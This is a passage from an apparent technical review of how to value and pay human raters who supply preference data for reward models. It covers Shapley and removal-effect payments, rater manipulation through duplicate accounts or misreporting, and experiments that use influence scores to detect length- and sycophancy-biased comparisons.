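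This protects against self-serving data but not against a shared mistake. If most raters prefer fluent answers with wrong doses, their test parts contain that preference. Adding the pharmacist's data to any coalition makes those test answers look less probable, so every contribution that the Shapley value averages over is negative. Only test parts from other careful judges would count in the pharmacist's favour. Sim and colleagues describe removing the trusted test set as "highly non-trivial" and note that earlier attempts guarantee honesty only in limited settings, such as when people's errors are independent. They also designed the mechanism for a few large contributors, such as hospitals, which can discuss the statistical model in advance and cannot easily register twice. Both conditions are harder to meet with a pool of several hundred part-time raters.

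### How many trusted answers a company needs

Since shared errors defeat most of these schemes, a company probably has to pay for some trusted answers. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of using them. One combines peer prediction with occasional checks against a trusted evaluator. The other uses only the checks, paying raters for matching the evaluator when there is a check and a flat fee otherwise.

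The second is simpler, and it makes honest effort a rater's best choice whatever the others do. Gao and colleagues prove that it also needs fewer trusted answers than any applicable peer-prediction scheme they knew of. Suppose the company checks 5% of comparisons against the evaluator's answers and pays $2 for each match. A careful rater who matches the evaluator 80% of the time earns, on average, three cents more per comparison than one who picks the longer response and matches half the time. This holds even if every other rater picks the longer response.

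Such checks assess one rater at a time. At the low end of the earlier estimate, 100 checks per rater, a pool of 380 raters would need 38,000 trusted answers. Pay by effect can use one trusted test set for everyone, with perhaps only a few thousand answers. This may be the best practical argument for it. However, pay by effect rewards only feedback that the test set covers and the model can learn. The pharmacist would earn money for a correct judgement about a rare drug under spot checks, but would earn nothing for it under pay by effect if the test set had no questions about such drugs.

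## How a measured value can rise without better feedback

Trusted test answers can make correct feedback profitable for raters, but they do not determine how credit is divided among them. A rater's share also depends on the number of accounts used to submit the work and on the utility function the company chooses, and both can change while the feedback stays the same. Raters who care how the finished model behaves have another reason to misreport, regardless of what they earn.

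### Copying answers under a second name

Unlike removal effects, the Shapley value gives credit to raters whose work duplicates someone else's. This becomes a weakness when one person registers as two raters. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) study games with diminishing returns, in which a contributor never adds more to a large coalition than to a smaller one inside it. They also assume that a copy adds nothing once the original or another copy is present. Under these conditions, they prove that registering again with the same data never lowers a contributor's total Shapley value, and raises it unless the contributor adds the same amount, on average, to coalitions of every size.

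In their worked example, a contributor in a pool of three adds 3 points alone, 2 when joining one other contributor and 1 when joining both. The Shapley value is the mean, 2. With a second account, whichever of the two joins first takes all the credit. The chance that at least one of them joins before both other contributors is 1/2, where a single account had a chance of 1/3. The weights on 3, 2 and 1 therefore become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the total rises to 7/3. Applying the formulas of Han and colleagues to further accounts gives:

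| Accounts | Shapley | Banzhaf | Removal effect | "Robust Shapley" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Very many | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As a contributor adds accounts, their total Shapley value rises toward what they are worth alone, with each new account adding less than the one before. Han and colleagues designed a variant, "Robust Shapley", to remove the incentive to add accounts by reducing the weight on small coalitions. Under this variant, the individual values no longer have to add up to the value of the whole group.

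Each of the ten interchangeable email raters has a Shapley value of 0.010. If one rater opens a second account, there are eleven equal players, and that rater's two accounts together get 0.018. With ten accounts, the rater would get 0.053. The topic is still worth 0.10 in total, so the gain comes entirely out of the other nine raters' pay.

Switching to Banzhaf values would prevent this only if the company paid each account its value without rescaling. All eleven accounts have the same Banzhaf value, so if the company rescales the values to spend a fixed budget, the person with two accounts gets two elevenths of the money, as under the Shapley value.

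The assumption that a copy adds nothing is also doubtful for reward models. The training loss counts a comparison twice if it appears twice, so the copy pulls the model further in the same direction. Suppose that, in the pool of A, B and C, A opens a second account and reports 1 again. The model's prediction moves from 2/3 to 3/4, closer to the expert's answer. A's total Shapley value across both accounts rises from 0.255 to 0.321, while B's falls from 0.255 to 0.160, though neither has supplied a new judgement.

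Copying lowers A's total removal effect from 0.139 to 0.097 in this small pool, but it can raise the total in a large one. Among the earlier 300 raters, one person who reports 1 has a removal effect of 0.00074. If that person adds a second account that also reports 1, each account has almost the same effect, and the total rises to 0.00147. The protection against copying that Han and colleagues prove for removal effects therefore depends on copies having no effect on the model.

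Their experiments support the assumption for a few large contributors. They trained neural networks on forest-cover records and two photo collections, with three to five honest contributors and one who copied. Copies added almost nothing to large coalitions, and the copier's share of the total Shapley value rose in every setting.

A hired rater has less opportunity to copy than a seller of datasets, because the company decides who sees which comparison. Copying is possible only if one person's two accounts receive the same comparison, or if two people who received the same comparison share an answer. Companies do send the same comparison to several raters to measure agreement, and a copied answer then looks like independent confirmation. Someone whose two accounts receive different comparisons has to judge each one, although the model may still learn nothing new from the second account.

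### Splitting one person's work

Splitting data across several names can raise a rater's measured value when the data are useful only in combination, whereas copying exploits overlap. Suppose a company will release a medical chatbot only if it passes tests on doses, drug interactions and tone. Rater A supplied all the comparisons on doses and interactions, and B supplied those on tone. Neither rater's data are worth anything without the other's, so each rater has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A had submitted the two medical topics under separate names, there would be three players, each with a value of 1/3, and A would collect 2/3 for the same comparisons.

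Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, use a game of this form to prove that no payment rule can both give every account its exact Shapley value and guarantee that nobody gains by using several accounts. The example proves this because the split raises exact Shapley payments from 1/2 to 2/3. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible utility function, and it applies only when the company cannot tell who owns an account.

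If n contributors are all indispensable and one of them splits into k accounts, that person's total value is multiplied by nk/(n + k − 1). With two accounts, the factor is 4/3 when there are two contributors and 1.82 when there are ten. Each extra account adds less, so even a modest cost per account limits how many are worth opening. In the chatbot case, a second account raises A's share by 1/6 of the total value and a third raises it by 1/12, so A would stop at two accounts if opening each one cost a tenth of the total.

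Under the Banzhaf value, the split again leaves A's total unchanged at 1/2 before rescaling, because each of the three accounts is worth 1/4 and A holds two of them. But the three values now sum to 3/4, so if the company scales them up to pay out everything, A gets 2/3.

Raters would gain nothing by splitting their work among several accounts if the company treated each comparison as a player and added up the values of each rater's comparisons, because the total would stay the same. Burnat and Davidson suggest combining such a rule with protection against copying. The protection is necessary because paying per comparison rewards volume, including repeated comparisons.

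The main proposal is to group items before valuing them. The company links items that look alike or come from the same source and treats each linked group as one player. It replaces duplicates with a single representative when it trains the models used for valuation, then divides each group's value among the accounts that contributed to it.

The test used artificial classification data with eight contributors, each holding 60 examples. Under the ordinary Shapley value, a contributor who duplicated data and used several accounts earned 1.74 times the honest amount. Grouping by similarity reduced this to 0.96, which removed the gain from cheating. But a contributor who divided distinct examples among three accounts earned 1.60 times the honest amount without grouping and 1.61 times with it. Only a version given the true owner of every account reduced this to 1.00.

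Grouping can also increase the gain from splitting. With a loose similarity cutoff, the method merged data from unrelated contributors, and the gain rose to 1.84. The defence worked with strict cutoffs on photographs but needed looser ones on news text.

This remedy is particularly hard to apply to preference comparisons. Two raters who judge the same pair of responses submit identical items whenever they agree, and on easy comparisons they usually agree because both are right. Burnat and Davidson point out that the submitted data cannot distinguish one person with two accounts from two independent people who gave the same answers. If the company merges the answers and divides the credit equally among accounts, the original problem returns within the group, because a rater who shares it with four others can raise their portion from a fifth to a third by adding an account.

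The company therefore needs evidence about people, such as identity documents, bank details or login records. A firm with its raters on a payroll already has most of this, so false names should be a small problem there. They are a bigger problem on open platforms, or where a subcontractor supplies the raters and reports only account numbers.

Even a perfect record of who owns each account would protect only the payments, because duplicated judgements still count more than once if the company trains the final model on the raw submissions.

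### The company's choice of utility function

A rater's value can also change because the company measures it differently. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, observe that a developer normally needs to specify how to train on the full dataset and how to choose the best model. To compute Shapley values, the developer must also specify what a model trained on a tiny fraction of the data is worth, and how much better one model is than another.

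Ordinary least-squares regression with 100 input variables, for example, has no unique solution with only 80 records. The company could use a different training method for such small coalitions, or it could treat them as worth no more than having no data. Both choices are defensible, and neither changes the model that users get. One widely used software package for data valuation ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the task.

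The values of A, B and C depend heavily on how many reports the company requires before it trains on them. Under the earlier calculation, C's value was −0.370 and A and B had 0.255 each. If the company decides that one report is too little to train on, any single rater leaves the prediction at its default. C's value then rises to −0.037 and A and B drop to 0.088 each, although the final model, its test loss and everyone's answers do not change. If the company required three reports, which would be hard to justify in so small a pool, all three raters would have a value of 0.046, including C, who made the model worse.

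A rater's measured value also depends on the scale of the score. Mean squared error and its square root rank models in the same order, but the gaps between models differ in size, and Shapley values are averages of those gaps. In classification, the company has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error. A filter for harmful responses can miss a dangerous one or block a harmless one, and raters who are good at spotting danger will earn more if the company gives misses more weight.

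Diehl and Wilson measured the effect of such choices on five public datasets, mostly medical and social. They varied the minimum coalition size up to a tenth of the data, switched between the two error measures, and changed the relative weight of false alarms from 1 to 1.5. In a credit dataset, changing only the minimum size shifted the median example's Shapley value by about five times the average value, and shifted some examples' values by 15 times the average. Data values are commonly used to discard the lowest-scoring tenth of the data. Across the datasets and choices tested, the utility function determined whether between 2% and 5% of examples would be kept or discarded.

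The payout figures may overstate the effect in practice, because Shapley values largely cancel in a big pool, so the average is small. In the earlier pool of 300, each rater who reported 1 had a value about 12 times the average, so a shift of five times the average would be less than half of that rater's pay. The experiments also valued single examples, while a rater's pay covers many, so some of the shifts could offset one another. However, the shifts did not vanish in random groups containing a tenth of the data, and a payer could still favour a chosen group as a whole.

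Finding the most favourable utility function takes little extra computation. Once the company has scored coalitions of each size, it can calculate everyone's pay under every possible minimum size without training another model. To compare different weightings of the two error rates, it can value each rater's effect on each rate separately and combine the results afterwards, because Shapley values are linear. Before any rescaling, a chosen group's total changes linearly with the weight, so the best weight for that group is always at one end of the defensible range.

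The choice of utility function can affect pay even when a company acts in good faith. The company still has to choose one, and Diehl and Wilson find no general principle that identifies the right choice. They propose outside constraints such as industry standards, agreement among the people affected, and records of how the company arrived at its function. A company could also fix the function before it sees any ratings, or run the same search openly and tell each rater the lowest and highest pay that a reasonable function would give.

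Removal effects are less exposed to these problems, since they use only the full pool and pools with one contributor missing. The treatment of small coalitions doesn't affect them, and a change of scale doesn't affect their ranking. Diehl and Wilson cite Han and colleagues to argue that removal effects are vulnerable to copying, but Han and colleagues prove the opposite under their own assumptions.

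A rater's measured value can also rise or fall because the company changes the utility function, the test set or who is in the pool. Of the ways a value can rise, hired raters can do least about this one, and they usually know none of these settings. A rater whose pay falls cannot tell whether their work got worse or the company changed a setting.

### Using measured values as prices

Even an agreed measure of contribution may be a poor way to set prices. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, study a market in which only the sellers know what it costs them to supply data. Each seller reports a cost, and the platform decides how much data to take from each to maximise the model's improvement minus the reported costs. It then pays each seller their removal effect or Shapley value.

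In a simulated market with one buyer and three sellers, a seller with a true cost of 5 earned the most by reporting a cost of 9 under removal-effect payments and 8 under Shapley payments. An exaggerated cost makes the platform take less data from that seller, and it may take more from the others to compensate. The seller's removal effect then includes the improvement from the others' extra data but does not subtract the cost of those data. The exaggeration made the market only about 2% less efficient under removal-effect payments and 8% under Shapley payments.

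The best-known remedy is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, which economists developed for auctions and public projects. It starts from the same removal effect but subtracts any increase in the other sellers' costs. Each seller then does best by reporting their true cost, whatever the others report. Fan and colleagues also examine a payment rule by the economist Roger Myerson and prove that it is the cheapest rule under which sellers are truthful and never lose money. The two rules are the same when the platform can take any amount from any seller. If data have diminishing returns, the total payment does not exceed what the data are worth to the buyers.

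This works because the platform knows how much the data improve each buyer's model. If buyers can misstate this improvement as well, no rule can produce the most efficient trade while keeping everyone truthful and willing to take part and avoiding a loss for the platform. A company that hires its own raters is both buyer and platform, so the first case applies, provided the raters trust its measurements.

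Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues (2025), in *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing*, propose using measured contribution to choose sellers rather than as the price itself. They divide each seller's asking price by the product of a quality score and an estimated contribution, and buy from the sellers with the lowest results first. A seller who asks $20 with a quality score of 0.8 and a contribution of 0.5 has a result of 50, and is chosen before one who asks $10 with a quality score of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.25, whose result is 80. The intended payment is the highest price at which the seller would still have been chosen. Anything that inflates a seller's measured contribution still helps them by improving their ranking.

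In these models, raters may misreport their costs, but their data are honest. This fits specialists who quote an hourly rate, such as doctors or lawyers, better than it fits most crowdworkers, who accept or refuse a rate the company has posted. Getting raters to report their costs truthfully also does not make them rate more carefully.

### Misreporting to steer the model

In the work on pay, contributors want money and don't care what the model does. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead assume that raters are unpaid and want the finished model to suit their own tastes. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do.

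In their simplest example, one rater values only the first of two features of a response and the other values only the second. Call the features brevity and warmth. A balanced response scores 1/2 on each, and a curt one scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The training method estimates what each rater values and chooses the response with the highest total. The first rater can change the result by pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity:

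| | Balanced response | Curt response |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's true value | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's true value | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| First rater's claimed value | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the false claim | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The model learns to give the balanced response when the reports are honest, but the first rater's false claim makes it learn to give the curt one. The first rater's satisfaction then rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.50 to 0. To make the claim, the first rater only has to choose colder responses over warmer ones in comparisons where they have no real preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same false claim also works against a method that maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied rater.

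They also prove that a single dishonest rater can destroy almost all of the benefit to the group. In the proof, the honest raters each mildly prefer one response, and the liar claims a preference as strong as all of theirs combined, based on a feature that nobody actually values. This is possible because the method estimates each rater's values separately and then adds them up.

An ordinary reward model trained on pooled comparisons gives a lone rater less power. The slope of the loss on any one comparison is at most one, so a rater who supplies one comparison in 380 cannot outweigh the rest by claiming to feel strongly. Raters still have an incentive to misreport, though. Earlier work cited by Kleine Buening and colleagues shows that standard training in effect combines preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters rank it above the others. Under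 that rule, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its closest rival last.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one that completely prevents manipulation, can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable total satisfaction. They derive this from a classic theorem about elections: with three or more possible winners, the only voting rule that nobody can manipulate is one that always follows a single voter. If that one rater's favourite response is worthless to everyone else, but their close second choice is everyone else's favourite, following them satisfies one person when it could have satisfied nearly everybody. With 380 raters, the worst case would be about 0.3% of the best total, though the loss would be small among raters who mostly agree.

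Their alternative leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median across raters, and trains the model to do well on a cautious version of those medians. If three raters value warmth at 0, 1 and 1, the median is 1. It stays at 1 even if the first rater claims −1 or −100, whereas a claim of −100 would lower the mean to about −33.

The gain from lying then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater. This result holds if each rater's score is a weighted sum of known features and the model can adjust every feature independently of the others. The second condition fails in the two-response example, where the model can only become briefer by giving up warmth. The guarantee on the model's quality also weakens as the number of raters, k, grows. One of its two error terms is proportional to k/√n, so keeping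 that term constant with twice as many raters takes four times as many comparisons from each.

Taking the median limits the influence of any lone rater far from the middle, whether a liar or an expert. If four raters give no weight to whether a dose is right and a pharmacist gives it a great deal, the median weight is zero, whereas the average would be a fifth of the pharmacist's weight. The method's target is the average satisfaction of the population the raters represent, and it approaches that target when the population's tastes are spread fairly evenly around the average. It therefore suits questions of preference, but not questions where one person may know the answer.

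Most hired raters are probably motivated less by a wish to steer the model than by pay and a wish to save effort. They may never use the model, they don't know what other raters prefer, and each has little influence. Steering is a more plausible motive for volunteers with a cause, an organised group, or anyone rating answers about politics or their own profession.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical, but a company that hires raters already pays them. If it pays by signed effect on a trusted test set that covers the disputed feature, the first rater would lose money by making the false claim about warmth. This might deter someone with a mild preference, but not someone who cares more about the model than the fee. If the company pays by unsigned effect, the rater who changed the model's answer would get both the preferred model and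 a bonus.

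## Experiments on human preference data and annotators

The mathematical results leave open how well measured effect identifies bad feedback in practice. Most experiments on human preference data have tested this by valuing individual comparisons. A few value whole datasets or leave out particular annotators' work.

### Finding biased comparisons

Min and colleagues tested influence scores on preference data by corrupting a public Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the more helpful of two responses. To imitate raters who favour length, they took a random fifth of 15,000 comparisons and reversed every choice of a shorter response, which flipped 6.56% of all the labels. To imitate raters who favour sycophancy (flattery or uncritical agreement with the user), they had two language models grade the responses for it, then flipped 4.17% of the labels in another 15,000 comparisons towards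 the more sycophantic response. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each set and checked whether the flipped comparisons received the most harmful scores.

The main measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped comparison gets a more harmful score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Influence scores reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. The best of the simpler statistical methods, which flags choices to which the reward model assigns a low probability, reached 0.616 and 0.585. GPT-4o, which judged the responses directly, caught fewer flipped comparisons at the same rate of false alarms.

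Despite these figures, most flagged comparisons would be false alarms, because flipped comparisons were rare. To catch 80% of the comparisons flipped for length, the company would also have to flag 34% of the others. In a set of 15,000, about 790 of the 5,500 flagged comparisons would have been flipped, or one in seven. For sycophancy, the share would be about one in sixteen. Some of the false alarms may have been real mistakes by the original raters, since the data contained errors before anyone flipped comparisons.

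The results also depend on test sets built to exclude the bias that Min and colleagues were looking for. In the length test set, the preferred response was always the shorter one. When they used a test set in which the preferred response was always longer, the flipped comparisons looked unusually helpful, and the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.202, about as far below the chance level of 0.5 as it had been above it.

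Length alone does not explain the result. A rule that flagged every comparison with a longer chosen response would catch all the flipped ones but also most of the others, for an AUC of about 0.64. Plausibly, the sign of a score depends on whether the rater's choice matches the test set's length preference, and its size depends partly on how unlikely the choice is under the reward model. Flipped choices tend to be unlikely, so their scores fall at one extreme or the other, depending on the test set. If so, the evidence that distinguished wrong choices from merely long ones came largely from the other raters, whose choices were used to train the reward model.

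The test set can be small, with about 50 comparisons enough for length and 100 for sycophancy, but it has to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues used 145 comparisons from another dataset, HelpSteer2, again ones where the better response was shorter, the AUC for length bias dropped from 0.80 to 0.62, barely above the score from the reward model's own confidence. The Anthropic prompts are mostly plain questions, such as how to travel from New York to Boston, while the HelpSteer2 prompts come from real ChatGPT users and range from "c#" to long lists of instructions. A company that scored all its raters on one general test set could therefore measure some of them much less accurately than others.

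To see whether the scores could improve a model, Min and colleagues reversed the labels of the comparisons with the most harmful scores and retrained:

| Training labels (length experiment) | Accuracy where the shorter response is better | Accuracy where the longer response is better |
|---|---|---|
| With the added bias | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| Most harmful 6.56% reversed | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| Most harmful 9.84% reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% |
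| Original labels, no added bias | 58.5% | 41.8% |

Accuracy rose on one test set but fell on the other. Weighted by the sizes of the two sets, overall accuracy rose only from 47% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. Min and colleagues suggest that reversing more labels than they had flipped also removed some bias already in the data. The model might equally have learned to prefer short responses, since its accuracy on the other set kept falling. The sycophancy results were better. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.9% where the less sycophantic response was better, and fell from 74% to 68% where the more sycophantic response was better.

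They also scored the original data, without any flipped labels. Four people, two of them authors of the paper, reviewed the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores and 100 random ones without seeing the original choices:

| Reviewers' verdict on the original choice | Length: top 100 | Length: random 100 | Sycophancy: top 100 | Sycophancy: random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 47 | 13 | 55 | 33 |
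| Right | 38 | 69 | 36 | 59 |
| Too close to call | 15 | 18 | 9 | 8 |

This is probably the best evidence that influence scores can find mistakes made by real raters. In the length experiment, the responses that raters had wrongly chosen often contained factual errors, so some of these disagreements were not just matters of taste. Still, a company that fined raters for every flagged comparison in that experiment would have punished 38 choices that the reviewers upheld. The test also covers only the most extreme 0.7% of scores, so it provides little evidence about the other 99.3%, which would determine most of a rater's pay.

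None of these results measure individual raters. The artificial bias was spread at random across the dataset, whereas real biases belong to particular raters, and Min and colleagues did not combine scores by rater. Combining them should help, because random errors partly cancel. If the scores of flipped and unflipped comparisons follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.80 means their averages are 1.19 standard deviations apart. A rater who lets length override their judgement on 10% of comparisons would then have an average score 0.12 standard deviations worse than a rater who never does. The standard error of a rater's average is 0.14 after 50 comparisons, which is too large to detect this difference reliably, but 0.03 after 1,000, which is small enough. This assumes that errors in the scores are independent, which is doubtful for a rater who always works on the same topic.

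### Advising a simulated rater

Measuring a rater's effect on a trained model might also help the rater improve. Min and colleagues tested this with two simulated raters, an expert called Alice and a non-expert called Bob. They used the HelpSteer2 dataset, in which people had scored each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice and Bob weighted these scores differently, and each picked the response with the higher weighted total.

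Alice's weights are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33. The first is for correctness and the last is for verbosity, which she dislikes. In one version, Bob's weights are 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3. If two responses differ only in that one is a point more correct and the other a point more verbose, Alice scores the more correct one 1.37 higher, while Bob scores the more verbose one 1.9 higher. Across five versions of Bob, he and Alice agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

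Bob labelled 8,218 comparisons to train a reward model, and Alice labelled 432 to test it. Min and colleagues calculated how much each of Bob's choices helped or harmed the model on Alice's test set. They treated the more harmful half as probable mistakes, then gave Bob new weights, which were the ones a standard classifier found best separated the two halves. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and even 50 of Alice's comparisons gave reasonably good results. Two methods based on how similar Bob's comparisons were to Alice's made agreement worse.

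The reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%, so a company that judged Bob by it would have seen little sign of how much his ratings had improved.

Because the raters were simulated, the experiment shows that the scores contain information about how Bob's priorities differ from Alice's, but not that a person could use that information. A program updated Bob's weights using thousands of scores, while a real rater might look at a few dozen examples. Bob's fault was also unusually simple, because he saw the same facts as Alice and only weighted them wrongly. A rater who doesn't know the right dose of a medicine needs to learn about medicines. Min and colleagues acknowledge that experts and non-experts might score even a single quality differently, and they recommend experiments with real people.

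### Removing or rechecking the worst comparisons

A company could also use influence scores to decide which comparisons to discard. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tried this on comparisons between two summaries of the same text. They trained a reward model with one billion parameters on about 8,500 comparisons, estimated each one's influence on 100 held-out comparisons, removed the most harmful training comparisons and retrained the model.

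Removing 10% of the data raised accuracy by 1.5%, the largest gain observed. The gain was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test comparisons, the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about 1.5 percentage points. Removing 15% left accuracy about the same as with all the data.

They report that influence scores chose better comparisons to remove than a simpler method that ignores curvature, which did about as well as random removal. Yet the two methods largely agreed on which comparisons were worst. If they removed mostly the same data, the difference in results may also be noise.

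To save computation, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias discarded the original texts and trained the reward model on the summaries alone. The model could learn which summaries read well but could not check whether they were accurate, so a rater who rejected a fluent summary because it misreported the text would look like a source of noise. This is the earlier case of correct feedback that a model cannot learn because its inputs lack the relevant fact. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that the harmful examples go against the consensus in the training data. Pruning could therefore remove correct but unpopular feedback along with the mistakes.

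Having people recheck the flagged data reduces this danger. *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (2026) describes an experiment on a reward model that scores generated videos. The experiment ranks labels by self-influence, the effect of a training example on the model's loss on that same example. Self-influence needs no test set. It is close to an unsigned effect, since an unusual label can score highly whether it is right or wrong.

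The researchers rechecked the 1% of labels with the highest self-influence on one quality, how well a video matches its text prompt. Many of the original scores were too low. Correcting these and retraining raised the rank correlation for that quality from 0.506 to 0.516, while correlations for the other four qualities changed by at most 0.003. The gain was small, but the researchers had rechecked few labels. Self-influence is unsigned, which makes it a bad basis for pay, but here they used it only to choose which labels to recheck. An unusual but correct label would be kept, provided that the person checking could recognise it as correct.

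### Valuing nine sources of preference data

Computing exact Shapley values normally requires a training run for every coalition. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid most of these runs for direct preference optimization and related methods.

The loss in these methods depends on how far the trained model has moved from its reference model. Tamine and colleagues train on one source at a time and use the current model as the reference for the next source. With perfect optimisation, each source then changes the relative log-probabilities of any two responses by the same amount, wherever it comes in the order. If training on source X alone raises the log-probability of one response relative to another by 0.5, and training on Y alone lowers it by 0.2, training on both should raise it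 by 0.3. The general formula for a coalition is

score of a response = log π₀ + the sum over sources i of (log πᵢ − log π₀)

where π₀ is the probability that the original model gives the response and πᵢ is the probability after training on source i alone. With nine sources, nine training runs are enough to calculate the scores for all 511 possible coalitions.

Real training is not perfect, so the researchers tested the formula on four families of small language models. They compared the preferences it calculated between pairs of responses with those of models trained on three, six or nine sources in turn. For comparison, they repeated the training with different random seeds. The formula's average error was never more than twice the average difference between these runs. The effect of changing the order of the sources also stayed within that limit.

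This accuracy may be good enough for large sources, but it is less reassuring for individual raters, whose effects are often smaller than the variation between training runs. The test also compared only preferences between responses. Checking the Shapley values themselves would have required all 511 runs.

The formula describes training on one source after another, but developers often pool their data, and this difference affects how much credit each source gets. Training on two identical datasets one after the other would move the model twice as far as training on one, while pooling only those two would have the same effect as using one of them.

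To calculate the Shapley values, Tamine and colleagues gave every coalition the same candidate responses to choose from and scored the choices with three existing reward models. The values were broadly consistent across reward models. Sources with a large positive value under one tended to have a positive value under the others, and several sources contributed little under any of them. However, two sources of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and UltraChat, differed clearly from the rest only under UltraRM. That reward model was not fully independent of the data, because it comes from the same project as UltraFeedback, the dataset that supplied all nine sources. If a company paid contributors by these values, its choice of reward model would change some contributors' pay even though their data stayed the same.

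The nine sources differ in where their prompts came from, and an AI model supplied the scores behind the preferences, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about human raters. Applying the method to a pool of 380 raters would take 380 training runs, each on one person's comparisons. The theory also assumes that each source's data determine a unique best model, but a rater's 50 comparisons about emails would leave the model's behaviour on most other topics undetermined.

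### Comparing individual annotators

Few experiments treat each rater as a separate source of data. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) did so in *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference*, but with simulated annotators. They divided 50,000 photographs among five annotators and replaced a random 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of each one's labels. In a harder test, three annotators labelled photographs of 200 bird species, with error rates of zero, one third and two thirds.

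The researchers trained a small model for each annotator on a sample of that person's labels and measured how well its outputs predicted the labels in a trusted reference set. They used these measurements to weight each annotator's data when training the final model. Compared with equal weights, this raised accuracy from 74.4% to 77.9% on the first dataset and from 52.5% to 57.6% on the bird dataset.

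The weights correlated closely with the test accuracy of models trained on each annotator's labels, at 0.99 for the five annotators and 0.98 for the three. For the five annotators, the correlation fell to 0.83 when Nguyen and Nguyen removed the labels from the reference set. When they used everyone's pooled labels instead of a reference set, it was 0.87.

These were easy conditions. Gaps of 20 percentage points between error rates are much wider than a company would expect among raters who had passed a screening test, and a correlation across five widely spaced points is not hard to achieve. The errors were also random, so the wrong labels were spread over the other categories, and the correct label was by far the most common one in the pool even with an average error rate of 40%. If four of the five annotators had made the same mistake, the pooled labels would have favoured it.

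The method measures how useful an annotator's data is on its own, not how much it adds to the other annotators' data. Ten equally good raters who cover the same topic would all get the same weight, which makes sense for judging skill but does not show whether the company needs all ten. The weights would also be an awkward basis for pay, because they depend on a setting as well as on the labels. With the setting used for five annotators, a one-point difference in the underlying score multiplies the weight by about ten, and a different setting would change that ratio even if the labels stayed the same.

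In *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations With Krippendorff's Alpha* (Nassar, Pavon-Harr and colleagues, 2019), four trained professionals and a larger number of crowdworkers drew boxes around people, vehicles and bicycles in the same images. The researchers gave each annotator a "vitality" score, which is the group's agreement with that annotator included minus its agreement without them. If agreement is 0.70 with an annotator and 0.75 without, the score is −0.05.

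This resembles a removal effect, but it measures the change in agreement instead of the change in a model. An annotator who spots a distant cyclist that everyone else missed lowers the group's agreement and so gets a worse score. Nassar and colleagues defend the measure by assuming that annotators share an understanding of the task, which would make their collective knowledge the best available standard. They report that selecting training data by agreement produced detectors with higher precision. But they also removed annotators who agreed less with the group from the evaluation data, so the higher precision may partly reflect a closer match between the training and test labels.

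Tschirschwitz, Benz and colleagues (2023), in *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?*, measured the effect of removing real annotators on a model. Their dataset consists of historical documents on which people had outlined and classified elements of the page layout. They divided the annotators into four groups of one to three people and trained a model without each group in turn. The two accuracy scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the model finds elements, judged by their exact outlines or by rectangular boxes:

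| Group left out | Share of annotations removed | Annotations per image in that group | Outline score | Box score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.8% | 11.4 | 42.4 | 47.1 |
| B | 38.4% | 13.8 | 44.1 | 49.8 |
| C | 18.2% | 7.5 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| D | 16.7% | 9.0 | 43.1 | 48.3 |

The model did best without group B, the largest group, even though leaving it out removed more than a third of the annotations. Tschirschwitz and colleagues conclude that choosing precise annotators matters, because the noise from less precise ones can outweigh the benefit of their extra data.

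Models trained on all the data had an average outline score of 41.9, so removing any of the four groups seemed to help, which would give every group a negative removal effect. More likely, conflicting outlines of the same element made training harder, since most images had labels from at least two people. Keeping only one person's labels for each image also raised the average, to 42.7. Group B still stands out, because the model trained without it beat the best (43.4) of five models trained on one person's labels per image.

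Group B may not have been careless, however. Its members marked nearly twice as many elements per image as those of group C, so they either worked on more crowded pages or divided the pages more finely. For the dataset's new test images, Tschirschwitz and colleagues merged the work of five expert annotators into one set of answers. Even a careful annotator would lose points against these answers if they drew outlines by a different convention. Each group also contained up to three people, so a good annotator could have been grouped with a bad one and shared the group's poor result.

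### Models that learn a contributor's habits

A contributor can also appear valuable because the model has learned to recognise their style. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for this effect in three datasets with questions or sentences written by crowdworkers, including MultiNLI, which Koh and colleagues also used.

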